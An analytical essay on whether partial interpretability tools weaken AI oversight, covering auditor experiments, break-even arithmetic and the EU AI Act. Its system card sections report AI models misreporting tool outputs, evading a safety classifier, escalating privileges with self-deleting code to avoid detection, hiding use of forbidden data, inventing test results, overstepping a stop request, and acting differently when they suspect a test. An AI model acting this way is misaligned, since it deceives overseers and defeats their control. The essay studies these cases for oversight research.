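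Neither experiment shows whether a tool makes an auditor stop too soon. In *AuditBench*, the software kept prompting the agent to continue until its budget ran out, so a tool could change what the agent did but not how much work it did. In the CHIVE test, the researchers measured only how good the predictions were. A human auditor with a deadline can stop early when a tool's output shows no sign of a fault. Even a tool that doesn't help auditors find faults could weaken oversight if they skipped useful checks because of it.

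Teams of people have taken part in similar audits. Sheshadri and colleagues mention one in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, and another in which seeing only the models' responses was not enough to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. These audits take many hours of work by scarce specialists, who can't repeat the test once they know the answer. Four teams are also far too few to measure how much any one tool helped.

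### When a tool wrongly reports that all is well

An auditor's tool can raise a false alarm or give a false assurance. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how AI auditors respond to both errors from a static-analysis tool, which examines computer code without running it. The tool's notes describe the code rather than the workings of an AI model, so it is not an interpretability tool. But the auditor's problem is similar, because it must decide how far to trust another system's account.

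Liu and Gao collected pairs of functions from real software, one with a security hole and one with the hole repaired. They asked eleven AI auditors to judge whether each function was safe, sometimes with notes from the tool. Some notes were accurate. Others falsely claimed that a missing safety check was present, or that a check in the repaired code was missing. An auditor could catch nearly all of these false claims by reading the code.

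Accurate notes barely helped the two models tested for this. False assurances did more harm than false alarms. With false assurances, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat detected 64% of the vulnerable functions, compared with 75% with accurate notes about the same code. Some of that drop probably came from losing a correct warning, since the accurate notes often pointed to the fault. False alarms improved the model's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. Among seven more models, false assurances significantly reduced detection in four, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any model.

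This is more dangerous for oversight than the reverse, which happened in the competition experiment. There, GPT-4's written reasons made people more willing to accept its objections but not its recommendations to pass.

Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each of the tool's claims separately, it refuted 76% of the false claims in the assurances and 79% of those in the alarms. Its errors therefore seem to come more from checking less than from being unable to judge the evidence, though false assurances were still somewhat harder to refute completely.

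Telling the auditor to be careful did not reliably improve detection. The most promising wording presented the tool's assurances as claims to verify. It raised detection from 64% to 82% at first, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, which could be chance. It worked better to check the claims in a separate step and then show the auditor which ones the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without reducing it when the notes were accurate. A second model, Alibaba's qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, but this could be chance. The separate step doubles the number of model calls.

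## Could partial interpretability weaken oversight overall?

If a tool's false assurances make an auditor miss faults that she would otherwise have found, she might do better without the tool. This worry applies to partial interpretability, meaning tools that reveal some of what drives a model's behaviour but can't show that they missed nothing. All the tools described so far are partial in this sense. The argument that they weaken oversight has five steps:

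1. The tools reveal some of a model's faults and miss others.
2. When a tool finds nothing wrong, people feel reassured.
3. People who feel reassured do less of their other checking.
4. The faults that the tools miss are the dangerous ones.
5. Overseers therefore catch fewer of the faults that matter than they would without the tools.

An opponent of this argument can deny any of its first four steps. Even if all four are true, a tool would still improve oversight overall if it caught more faults than people missed by checking less.

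### How much a clean result is worth

Almost everyone, including the tools' strongest supporters, accepts that they miss things. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025) reports that Anthropic, which he co-founded, used sparse autoencoders to find over 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, so the researchers had probably found about 3% at most. Concepts aren't faults, so this figure doesn't measure the share of faults the tools would catch. But the *AuditBench* and CHIVE experiments, which tested the tools more directly, found little or no benefit from them.

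Some participants in online forums about AI alignment think a tool that checks only part of a model is useful mainly as a step towards one that checks all of it, because what matters is a guarantee that nothing dangerous remains. They are right when the goal is to certify that a potentially catastrophic model is safe, but the claim is too strong for oversight in general. A code reviewer who finds one security hole has prevented some harm, even if she can't prove that there are no others.

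Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped the field would provide something closer to a guarantee. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, because he sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. One of Nanda's reasons is that it is very hard to prove a negative. Researchers could confirm that a model has a mechanism for deception by finding it, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. Nobody knows whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90% of the model or 99.99%.

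A clean result is still some evidence that a model has no serious fault. Suppose that 10 in every 100 models have a serious hidden fault, and a tool detects the fault 30% of the time with no false alarms. It flags three of the models. Of the 97 that look clean, seven are faulty, so a clean result should lower an auditor's estimate of the risk from 10% to about 7%. She could reasonably relax a little, but it would be a mistake to relax as though the risk were almost gone.

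### Why people may feel too safe

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) warns of this in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a long critique of the field. He recalls spending five hours on the mechanisms that language models use to copy patterns and feeling that he understood far more, a feeling he came to distrust. He also points to methods for highlighting the important parts of an image, most of which proved misleading when researchers tested them. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' experiment made a similar mistake, since those who saw scrambled charts rated a model about as ready to deploy as those who saw the real ones.

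*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the "false sense of security problem". It discusses the problem for AI alignment work in general, which it defines broadly enough to include interpretability. In the simplest case, people misjudge a particular system. The paper's example is a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled its evaluators.

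If a method works on current systems but won't work on more capable ones, people may also draw the wrong conclusion about AI in general. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which misbehaved in public, though Microsoft could apparently have prevented much of this with existing training techniques. They think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, because the episode made more people aware of the problem without causing much harm, and the same techniques might have failed on later models. An interpretability tool that catches the crude faults of today's models could likewise remove a useful warning.

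Outsiders have particular trouble judging how much interpretability findings should reassure them. Few people can evaluate a claim about a model's activations the way anyone can judge a transcript in which the model lies to a user, so they have to take the developer's word for it. A developer who wants to look responsible has a reason to exaggerate, and Guest and colleagues call such exaggeration "safety-washing". They recommend that external auditors assess high-risk systems and that developers make clear whether a safety method is likely to keep working as systems improve.

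### From reassurance to fewer checks

The third step has the weakest direct evidence. None of the experiments described so far measured whether people check less after a tool that reads activations reports no problem. The closest evidence is from related cases, such as the developers who read a coding agent's plan instead of its code, and the AI auditors that caught fewer vulnerabilities after false assurances from a code-analysis tool. These cases make the step plausible but don't show how large the effect would be.

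Other checks can shrink even if interpretability reassures no one. Segerie complains partly that interpretability takes up researchers who could do something more useful, such as attacking models to find their weaknesses, monitoring their written reasoning or working on regulation. At one advanced training programme in 2023, 14 of 16 research projects were about interpretability, and another organisation's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. But these figures don't show that other work lost anyone, because some of those newcomers might never have entered the field without interpretability. Segerie also thinks attracting people is the best use anyone has found for interpretability.

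Managers may also respond to a tool by deploying a riskier system. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" between very unsafe and very safe systems. A developer won't release a system that would probably cause a disaster, because the developer would suffer too, and a very safe system does little harm when released. In between, releasing the system may be profitable for the developer but too risky for everyone else, who share the danger but get less of the profit. Guest and colleagues call this risk compensation. Trammell's model shows how it can happen even when the developer judges the risk correctly, so better information about the system wouldn't solve it. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that let a regulator block a release, and limits on how many organisations can release dangerous systems.

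### The break-even point

Suppose an interpretability tool catches 30% of faults and a company's other checks catch 60%. Suppose also that the tool is as likely to catch a fault the other checks miss as one they find. Of 100 faults, the other checks miss 40. The tool catches 12 of those, so 28 get through.

Now suppose that people relax and the other checks catch less. Let *o* be the share of faults these checks caught before the company had the tool, *r* the share they catch now, and *t* the share the tool catches. The share that gets through both is (1 − *r*) × (1 − *t*). This equals the original share, 1 − *o*, when

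*r* = (*o* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*).

With the figures above, *r* is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 43%. The company benefits from the tool only as long as its other checks still catch more than 43% of faults.

How much overseers can relax their other checks before oversight becomes weaker overall depends heavily on how good those checks were originally. The table shows this for a tool that catches 30% of faults.

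| Caught by other checks before the tool | Missed with the tool if nobody relaxes | Lowest catch rate for other checks before the benefit is gone | Share of their finds that other checks can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 14% | 64% |
| 60% | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| 80% | 14% | 71% | 11% |
| 95% | 3.5% | 93% | 2% |

The argument that partial interpretability weakens oversight is most worrying where oversight is already good. A company with excellent checks can lose the tool's whole benefit if those checks become just over two percentage points less effective, while a company with poor checks would have to abandon most of them before the tool did net harm.

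How much testing a reviewer can skip depends on how many faults each hour of testing catches. If each hour catches half of the faults that remain, as assumed earlier, catching 60% takes about 79 minutes and catching 43% takes about 48. She can therefore cut 31 minutes, or 39% of her time, before she cancels the tool's benefit. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment cut their effort by nearly 40% when their AI assistant became more precise, and a reduction of that size would cancel the whole benefit here. But the recruiters' assistant did part of their job for them, and an interpretability tool might not affect people's effort as much.

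### When the tool and the other checks miss the same faults

The independence assumption matters as much as the catch rates. A tool that catches 30% of faults could catch only faults the other checks miss, or only faults they already catch. In both cases below, the other checks initially catch 60% of faults.

| Faults the tool catches | Missed if nobody relaxes | Lowest catch rate for other checks before the benefit is gone |
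|---|---|---|
| Only faults that other checks miss | 10% | 30% |
| Faults of both kinds, independently | 28% | 43% |
| Only faults that other checks find | 40% | 60% |

The tool in the bottom row adds nothing to what the other checks catch, so any general relaxation of those checks would let more faults through. If the share they catch fell evenly from 60% to 50%, the share of faults missed would rise from 40% to 45%. The company could safely drop only the checks that duplicate what the tool does, and it would need to know which ones those were.

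*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much it can matter whether safeguards fail in the same cases. Ten safeguards that each fail independently 10% of the time will all fail together in only one in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate is 10%, the same as for a single safeguard. Even if only 1% of cases involve a kind of model that defeats every safeguard, the combined failure rate can't be lower than 1%, however many safeguards there are.

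Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Their example of an interpretability method is representation engineering, which finds the patterns of activation that go with concepts such as honesty and can strengthen or weaken those patterns. They judge it vulnerable to two of the seven conditions, compared with five for training on human ratings, which supports using interpretability alongside other methods. But the two conditions, models that become deceptive early in training and models that behave well in training but dangerously elsewhere, also defeat training on human ratings. The two methods therefore share weaknesses in the cases where a company would most want a second method to work. Dung and Mai describe these theoretical judgements as highly exploratory, so the true amount of overlap is still unknown.

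Nanda, whom Dung and Mai cite, concludes from the same reasoning that interpretability is best thought of as one layer in a broader defence. A layer that misses a lot can still be useful if it misses different things from the others. For example, he suggests running lightweight detectors on a model's activations all the time and using more intensive tests when a detector flags something.

That arrangement is sensible if the company can't afford to run the expensive tests on everything. It does harm if the company used to run them on everything and now runs them only when a detector flags something. If the detector catches 30% of faults and the later tests confirm 60% of those, the company catches only 18%, down from 60%. The later tests can't catch the faults the detector misses, because they never run on those cases. A company could reduce this problem by also testing a random sample of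 the cases that the detector passes.

### When the missed faults are the dangerous ones

With an interpretability tool, a company can catch more faults overall but fewer serious ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 faults are minor and 20 are serious. Without the tool, the company's other checks catch 60% of each kind, so it misses 32 minor faults and eight serious ones. The tool catches 30% of the minor faults and none of the serious ones, but the other checks now catch only 50% of the faults that remain. The company then misses 28 minor faults and ten serious ones. That is two fewer in total, but the company is worse off if a serious fault does more than twice as much harm as a minor one.

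Interpretability tools may do badly on the most serious faults. A model that was trying to deceive its developers might learn to hide its intentions from the tools. Or a dangerous model might not yet have a plan for them to find. Segerie quotes the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who compares such a model to a factory cleaning robot that has never thought about what it would do in a jungle. The model might behave well because it reasons that this is the best policy while people are watching. It might start planning to seize power only when it gets the chance, so even an accurate reading taken before then could fail to reveal the danger.

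Segerie also argues that nobody can tell from a list of a model's concepts whether the model is dangerous. A model with a feature that responds to guns may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising guns. The abilities that make models dangerous, such as hacking or understanding their own situation, come from many harmless parts working together.

On the other hand, a model can give whatever answers its developers want to hear, but faking its internal processing may be much harder. Amodei compares questioning a model about deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which is not useless but is clearly unreliable. Reading activations at least gives developers evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers. The *AuditBench* results are not encouraging, because the tools helped least with the models trained most strongly not to confess, though researchers had planted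 the faults in those models.

#### Removing only the faults the tool can see

Using a tool to choose or train models can make its blind spots more important. Suppose a company builds 100 models, 20 of which have a serious fault. The tool flags six of the faulty models and the company scraps them. Of the 94 left, 14 are faulty, so the share has fallen from 20% to about 15%. The company benefits in this example, although some of the forum arguments imply that a partial tool stops being useful after even this much selection.

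However, the tool can't detect the fault in any of the 14. If the company runs the tool again before release and gets 94 clean results, it learns nothing new. An executive who still credited the tool with catching 30% of the remaining faults would be counting its benefit twice.

The danger is greater if the company trains the six flagged models until their readings look clean. The training might remove the fault or only hide it. If it hid the fault in all six, the company would still have 20 faulty models, but the tool would now pass all of them. Overseers who relaxed because of those results would be worse off than if they had no tool.

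Amodei gives similar advice in a footnote. He compares interpretability to the test set in machine learning, the data that researchers hold back to check what a model has learned. He says developers should be very reluctant to train a production model on a tool's readings, because that destroys the readings' independence. They should also avoid consulting the tool too often during development, since each change they make in response lets the test influence the training a little.

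### Could safety tools make the first disaster worse?

The argument so far depends on somebody checking less or releasing something riskier because they feel safe. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue that a safety measure can do harm even if everyone stays as careful as ever. The earlier example of the climber and her chalk comes from their paper, *AI Safety*. If the climber is certain to fall at some point, they argue, it would be kinder to refuse her the chalk and let her fall from four feet rather than from higher up.

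They apply the same reasoning to AI. They assume that AI will eventually cause a disaster, which they define as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. They expect things to be worse the more powerful AI is when this first happens. Safety measures postpone the first disaster until AI is more powerful. So if people shouldn't do what they expect to make the world worse, they shouldn't provide the safety measures. The philosophers offer this partly as a puzzle, since most readers will reject the conclusion and then have to decide which premise is false.

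A made-up example shows how the argument works. Suppose that a disaster this year would do one unit of harm, and that the figure grows by 20% a year as AI becomes more powerful. If the chance of a first disaster is *p* in every year, the expected harm from it is

*p* ÷ [1 − 1.2 × (1 − *p*)],

as long as *p* is more than one in six. With a 50% chance each year, the expected harm is 1.25 units. If a safety measure reduces the chance to 25%, the expected harm doubles to 2.5. Below one in six, it has no limit, because the harm grows faster than the chance of avoiding a disaster shrinks.

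#### The replies

One reply is that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues call this optimism and tentatively place interpretability research in this category. If the yearly chance of disaster starts at 25% and halves every year, the chance that a disaster ever happens is 42%. The expected harm is then about 0.5 units, compared with 1.25 in the example without the safety measure.

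They answer that safeguards depend on fallible people and equipment, so the yearly chance of disaster can't keep falling towards zero. If it stopped at 1%, a disaster would still be certain in the long run, and the expected harm would again have no limit. They add that precise control is much harder than destruction. But the harm has no limit in this example only because it grows by 20% a year forever. They acknowledge in a footnote that once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, extra height makes no difference. Likewise, if the harm AI can do has a maximum, delaying a disaster once that maximum is reached doesn't make it worse.

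Another reply is to soften the fall instead of preventing it. The philosophers doubt this would be enough, because undoing widespread damage takes far more precision than causing it, and some losses are permanent. But they accept that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea, since the climber can use them both to go up and to slow her fall. An interpretability tool might work like this if it helped people understand a failure as it happened and stop it from spreading.

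According to the remaining replies, a measure shouldn't be judged by the first disaster alone. In the example, reducing the yearly chance from 50% to 25% doubles the average wait for a disaster from two years to four, which gives people longer to enjoy the benefits of AI. There may also be more than one disaster. The paper describes a hypothetical terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, but nobody would give that as a reason to let the village be destroyed. The philosophers agree about that case but reply that disasters in AI are less certain, that an early one might make a later one less likely, and that safety measures could bring the worst disaster closer by attracting investment.

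The argument therefore depends largely on what people would do after a small disaster. If they would stop or become much more careful, the philosophers have a point. If companies would carry on, withholding safety measures would lead to both the small disaster and the large one. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper observes that people are rushing ahead even without any promising way to align AI. Another objects that the main safety measure many advocates want is a pause, which is more like asking the climber to stop than giving her chalk.

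The argument also applies to every measure that postpones a disaster, including careful human review, so it is not a reason for a company to prefer its other checks to an interpretability tool.

### When a tool raises the alarm

The best reply to the five-step argument is that a tool can make people more vigilant. The second step covers only the case where the tool finds nothing. If the tool reveals a fault that nobody suspected, people have a reason to check everything more carefully, including things the tool can't detect.

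Amodei argues that opacity is the greater danger, and he traces many of the risks of AI to the fact that nobody understands how the models work. Developers can neither rule out that a model is deceptive nor catch it having deceptive thoughts. As a result, some people find the theoretical arguments about deception completely convincing while others find them laughable, and it is hard to build support for doing anything. Amodei thinks interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that would change this. If that evidence came from a model too weak to do much harm, it could provide, without a disaster, the early warning that Cappelen and colleagues hope to get from a small one.

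He also regards interpretability as "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. He said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. A tool that independently caught half of all faults would give overseers much more room for error. If other checks initially caught 60% of faults, that rate could fall to 20% before the tool's benefit was gone. However, even a tool that detected most problems could miss most of the dangerous ones.

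A tool that sometimes reassures people can still improve oversight overall if it alarms them often enough. In the original example, the other checks catch 60% of faults and the tool catches 30%. Without the tool, the company would miss 40% of faults. If a run of clean results lets the other checks slip to 35%, the company misses 45.5% even with the tool. If the tool then reveals an unexpected fault and the other checks rise to 70%, the company misses only 21%. The tool therefore reduces missed faults overall if the company is in this alert state for more than about 22% of its audits. That could easily happen while models have many visible faults. It is less likely when they have few, or when people relax again a week after each alarm.

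If a developer announced that it had discovered deception in a model, Segerie would expect it to have done so mainly by ordinary prompting rather than with interpretability tools. *AuditBench* supports him, since the best tools it tested only prompted the model. But he also hoped that overseers could rely on models' written reasoning, which has become less useful for monitoring some recent models. If this continues, reading activations could become more valuable even if the methods don't improve.

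In a later review of his own essay, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie says that some of its claims are now incorrect and that progress in interpretability seems more feasible, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. He still thinks people can easily fool themselves into believing they understand a model. His essay had argued for building AI that is safe by design, so that nobody needs to inspect its internals. One commenter on the AI Alignment Forum replied that developers would achieve this by understanding what happens inside a network.

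Some researchers doubt that readings of activations could convince the public or a government of anything, because people want to see a model misbehave. A reading can still help an auditor decide where to look. If it suggests that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, she can try to produce that difference in its behaviour. Nanda values interpretability tools partly because other methods can check the ideas they suggest. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how his team gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now chooses work that it can test on today's models.

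A confirmed fault can also improve oversight after the alarm has faded, because the company can write a test for that kind of fault and run it on every later model, whatever the interpretability tool reports. Adding this test raises the share of faults that the company's other checks catch.

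## Do developers and regulators let interpretability replace other checks?

Anthropic has published several cases in which activation readings affected how it judged a new model, but it doesn't report in any of them that it dropped another check because a reading was reassuring. These cases come from its system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, so they are the company's own accounts and don't show what OpenAI or Google DeepMind do. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not whether the companies rely too much on the tests they report.

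### A misreported answer

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a case where interpretability was partly reassuring and partly worrying. In an automated behavioural test, a software tool gave the model the wrong answer to a maths problem, 492 instead of 491. The model claimed the tool had returned 491. Sparse autoencoder features related to deception were active, so researchers investigated whether the model had meant to deceive.

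Anthropic used an attribution graph, which maps how a model's internal features influence one another and its output. The graph suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and that this result outweighed the number from the tool. If so, the false report was a mistake rather than a lie. But features for deception became active after the model wrote its answer, and an interpretability tool that describes activations in English produced the sentence "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't set out to deceive anyone but had then recognised that its answer was misleading.

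Despite the reassuring explanation, Anthropic's summary of the model's problems still includes falsifying the results of tools that fail or return something unexpected.

### A workaround and two cover-ups

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains a more reassuring reading. An early version of the model was writing a script when a safety classifier, a program that screens an agent's actions, blocked it from including a dangerous permission setting. The model agreed with the block, then left a place in the script where the user could add the setting later.

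Sparse autoencoder features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as the model worked around the check. The English descriptions of its activations were more favourable, including the phrase "the task legitimately requires this exact pattern". Anthropic interpreted both results to mean that the model knew it was getting around a check but didn't think this was wrong. The classifier was still running and also blocked the workaround, so the safeguard worked regardless of what the model believed. The model then wrote a clean script.

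In another episode, an alarming reading of the model's activations gave researchers a reason to doubt an innocent explanation. The model lacked permission to edit some files, so it found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and it designed the code to delete itself afterwards. Its written comment gave the plausible reason that this would keep later file comparisons tidy, but the description of its activations called it a "cleanup to avoid detection".

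In a third episode, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search showed it the answer to its task. It submitted the answer without admitting this, and widened the margin of error so that it would look "tight but not implausibly tight". It wrote that phrase in its visible reasoning, so anyone who read the transcript could have caught the cover-up without interpretability tools.

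Anthropic did use readings to judge how the third episode began. No worrying entries were active when the model wrote the search, and the company took this as a sign that the model had seen the answer by accident. That may be right, but the conclusion relies on the tool finding nothing. Elsewhere in the same card, English descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how a grader would score its work, while the sparse autoencoder showed no sign of this. Anthropic suspected that the autoencoder was too limited to detect it. If so, the absence of worrying entries in the database case is also weak evidence.

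Anthropic's monitoring found clear examples of these cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent, and none involved the final version of the model.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a safety test might behave better during the test than in real use. Anthropic has cited interpretability as one reason not to worry too much about this, so interpretability might be replacing another check here.

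Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, received early versions of Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. It found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo thought it would learn little without substantial and lengthy further experiments, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic wrote in its system card for the model that such awareness was not preventing the company from learning about important problems. It based this on improved tests, interpretability tools and the model's behaviour in pilot use.

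An outside assessment was therefore missing, and Anthropic used interpretability as part of its case for trusting the evidence it had. Still, this isn't an example of interpretability replacing another check, since Apollo made its decision for its own reasons and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model.

Interpretability also gave Anthropic a reason to trust its tests less. Researchers suppressed several of the model's internal representations of being tested and reran the behavioural audit. Suppressing one of them moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly helping with misuse or following harmful instructions. The model then misbehaved more often than the previous model, Opus 4.5, did without any suppression. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 might help with misuse more often in real use than its tests suggested. But it also noted that representing a situation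 as a possible test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case suppressing that representation would make it behave worse than it normally does.

Anthropic read Mythos Preview's activations to estimate how often the model suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. It found signs of this in about 29% of conversations in its main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic considered this rate low enough, given its other evidence, to believe that it understood reasonably well how the model behaves in unusual situations.

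It is hard to know how reassuring 29% should be, because Anthropic had not measured earlier models this way. The figure also depends on whether turns or whole investigations are counted. Only 7.6% of the model's individual turns showed clear awareness of a test, spoken or unspoken, but more than half of the full investigations contained some unspoken awareness. An investigation can include several conversations, and some end with an open discussion of the test. A second method of detecting awareness agreed only weakly with the first.

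### Alarming readings in later models

An alarming interpretability reading improves oversight only if somebody acts on it. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, and that interpretability readings indicated it was aware at the time that it was breaking the rules. Anthropic released the model, but its assessment also drew on staff reports, monitoring of internal use, a review of training data and outside testing.

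Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists ten patterns found with a natural-language autoencoder. In one, the model reasons at length about whether to take a harmful action that it seems to have already decided on. In another, it takes an opportunity to do something unauthorised while believing the opportunity is part of a test. Anthropic found the patterns consistent with earlier models and considered none of them a sign of significant misalignment.

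That may be a sound judgement, but similarity to earlier models is little reassurance if those models had the same fault. People may get used to alarming readings, especially when each new model produces more of them and nothing terrible has happened yet. Anthropic did raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, so the models' behaviour seems to have mattered more than the readings.

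The September method couldn't replace behavioural monitoring because it relied on transcripts that monitoring had already flagged. An AI investigator used the autoencoder on those transcripts, and people reviewed the resulting patterns. This could explain a known problem but would miss a model that hid its intentions well enough to avoid being flagged. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had also searched samples of training transcripts directly for worrying activations, which gave it a chance of finding problems that monitoring had missed.

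### What a reading adds to the transcript

Karvonen and colleagues found that activation readings did not help AI models predict the effects of changing a prompt. They also point out that most system card case studies using such readings lack a comparison with what someone could learn from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, there is generally no way to tell how much the tool added. Three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the fourth did the research through its fellows programme.

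In the database cover-up, the readings included "Avoid suspicion", but the model's visible reasoning already contained the same idea. In the case of the self-deleting code, the visible explanation was more innocent, so the reading may have added more. A fair test of what readings add would give some investigators only the transcript and others both, then compare their conclusions.

The researchers recommend that developers separate what is visible in a transcript from what only a tool reveals. The September card, which came out eleven days after their work, partly does this. Its AI investigator looked specifically for differences between the readings and what the model said or did. In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and claimed that one version had won decisively in its test runs. The model could not run code, so the transcript alone showed that the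 claim was false. The readings also included the words "never actually ran it in the session", which suggests that the model knew it was inventing the result. But Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with an investigator that had no readings.

Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on readings as only suggestive, and this applies to the permission workaround. Researchers could test whether the model's belief mattered by changing the prompt to make clear that workarounds are forbidden, though it is often hard to change only that belief. In the misreported maths answer, the deception entries became active after the model had answered, so they can't establish that it intended to deceive.

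This caution applies less directly to attribution graphs and to experiments that suppress a representation. Both are meant to find causes, and the researchers did not test either.

### Looser oversight without interpretability

The clearest relaxation of oversight in these cards came from trust in a model's behavior rather than from interpretability. Anthropic says Mythos Preview seemed unusually reliable and well aligned in testing and early internal use, so staff used it more broadly than earlier models, often with more access and less frequent human involvement. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire her for harder climbs.

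Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations for every user. The company admits it didn't know how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them internally. This looks a lot like risk compensation, although people also have good reasons to use a more capable model for more things.

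Interpretability may have contributed slightly. Anthropic's alignment, interpretability and security teams reviewed the model for 24 hours before the company allowed widespread internal use. Anthropic had added this check because the model was so capable. The teams found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. But they missed the most concerning behaviour, which Anthropic found only by monitoring internal use. If the company had treated the review as a reason to stop monitoring, it might not have found the problem.

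### What records would show a replacement

A documented case would need evidence that a check shrank and that an interpretability result was the reason. Comparing system cards can help show whether a check shrank. The June card has separate sections on alignment testing by the UK AI Security Institute and by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, while the September card has neither. This may not mean that interpretability replaced outside testers, because the part on activation readings also shrank, from about 20 pages to four. The September model was a smaller update, and the company may simply have written a shorter report.

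Internal records would be better evidence. While testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an AI monitor to check about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code. Suppose it cut this to 5% for a later model and justified the cut in an internal memo by citing a month of activation readings that showed no problems. Interpretability would then clearly have replaced some of the monitoring, though the change might still be sensible if the readings caught the same problems at lower cost. Without the memo, the cut could equally be due to the expense of monitoring or a better way of choosing which actions to check.

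Other useful records would include how many transcripts experts read for each model, how long outside testers had access, and what permissions staff gave the model before and after a reassuring result. System cards include some of this information, but not consistently enough to track how the use of a check changes from one model to the next.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act cover high-risk systems, such as those employers use to rank job applicants. They don't govern how a developer like Anthropic weighs readings when it assesses a general-purpose model, which falls under separate rules. The EU has also postponed both articles until 2 December 2027 for most sensitive uses, including recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

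Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limitations and human oversight measures. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 13 doesn't create a general requirement to explain every decision in writing, let alone to read the model's activations.

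Article 14, the human oversight rule, requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. The rule emphasizes this risk for systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions. However, a person can be aware of automation bias and still approve everything on the screen without checking it.

Suppose an employer buys a system that ranks job applicants and explains each ranking in a paragraph. The manual lists the system's weaknesses, and every recruiter takes a short course on automation bias. But recruiters now spend one minute on each application, down from four before the explanations were added, and they correct half as many of the system's mistakes. Oversight would have become worse even though the paperwork looked better.

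A regulator could still challenge the employer and the provider, because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight and measures that match the risk. The regulator could argue that a recruiter who never questions a ranking isn't overseeing it, but would need evidence. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and those logs might show how often recruiters override a ranking. But a low override rate could mean either that recruiters have stopped checking the rankings or that the rankings are good.

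The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. A better explanation doesn't remove the requirement to carry out this check, but both people could still glance at the same persuasive explanation and agree.

A regulator could get a clearer answer by having the employer plant wrongly ranked applications, then comparing how many the recruiters correct with and without the explanations. A company could similarly plant faults in code to test its reviewers.
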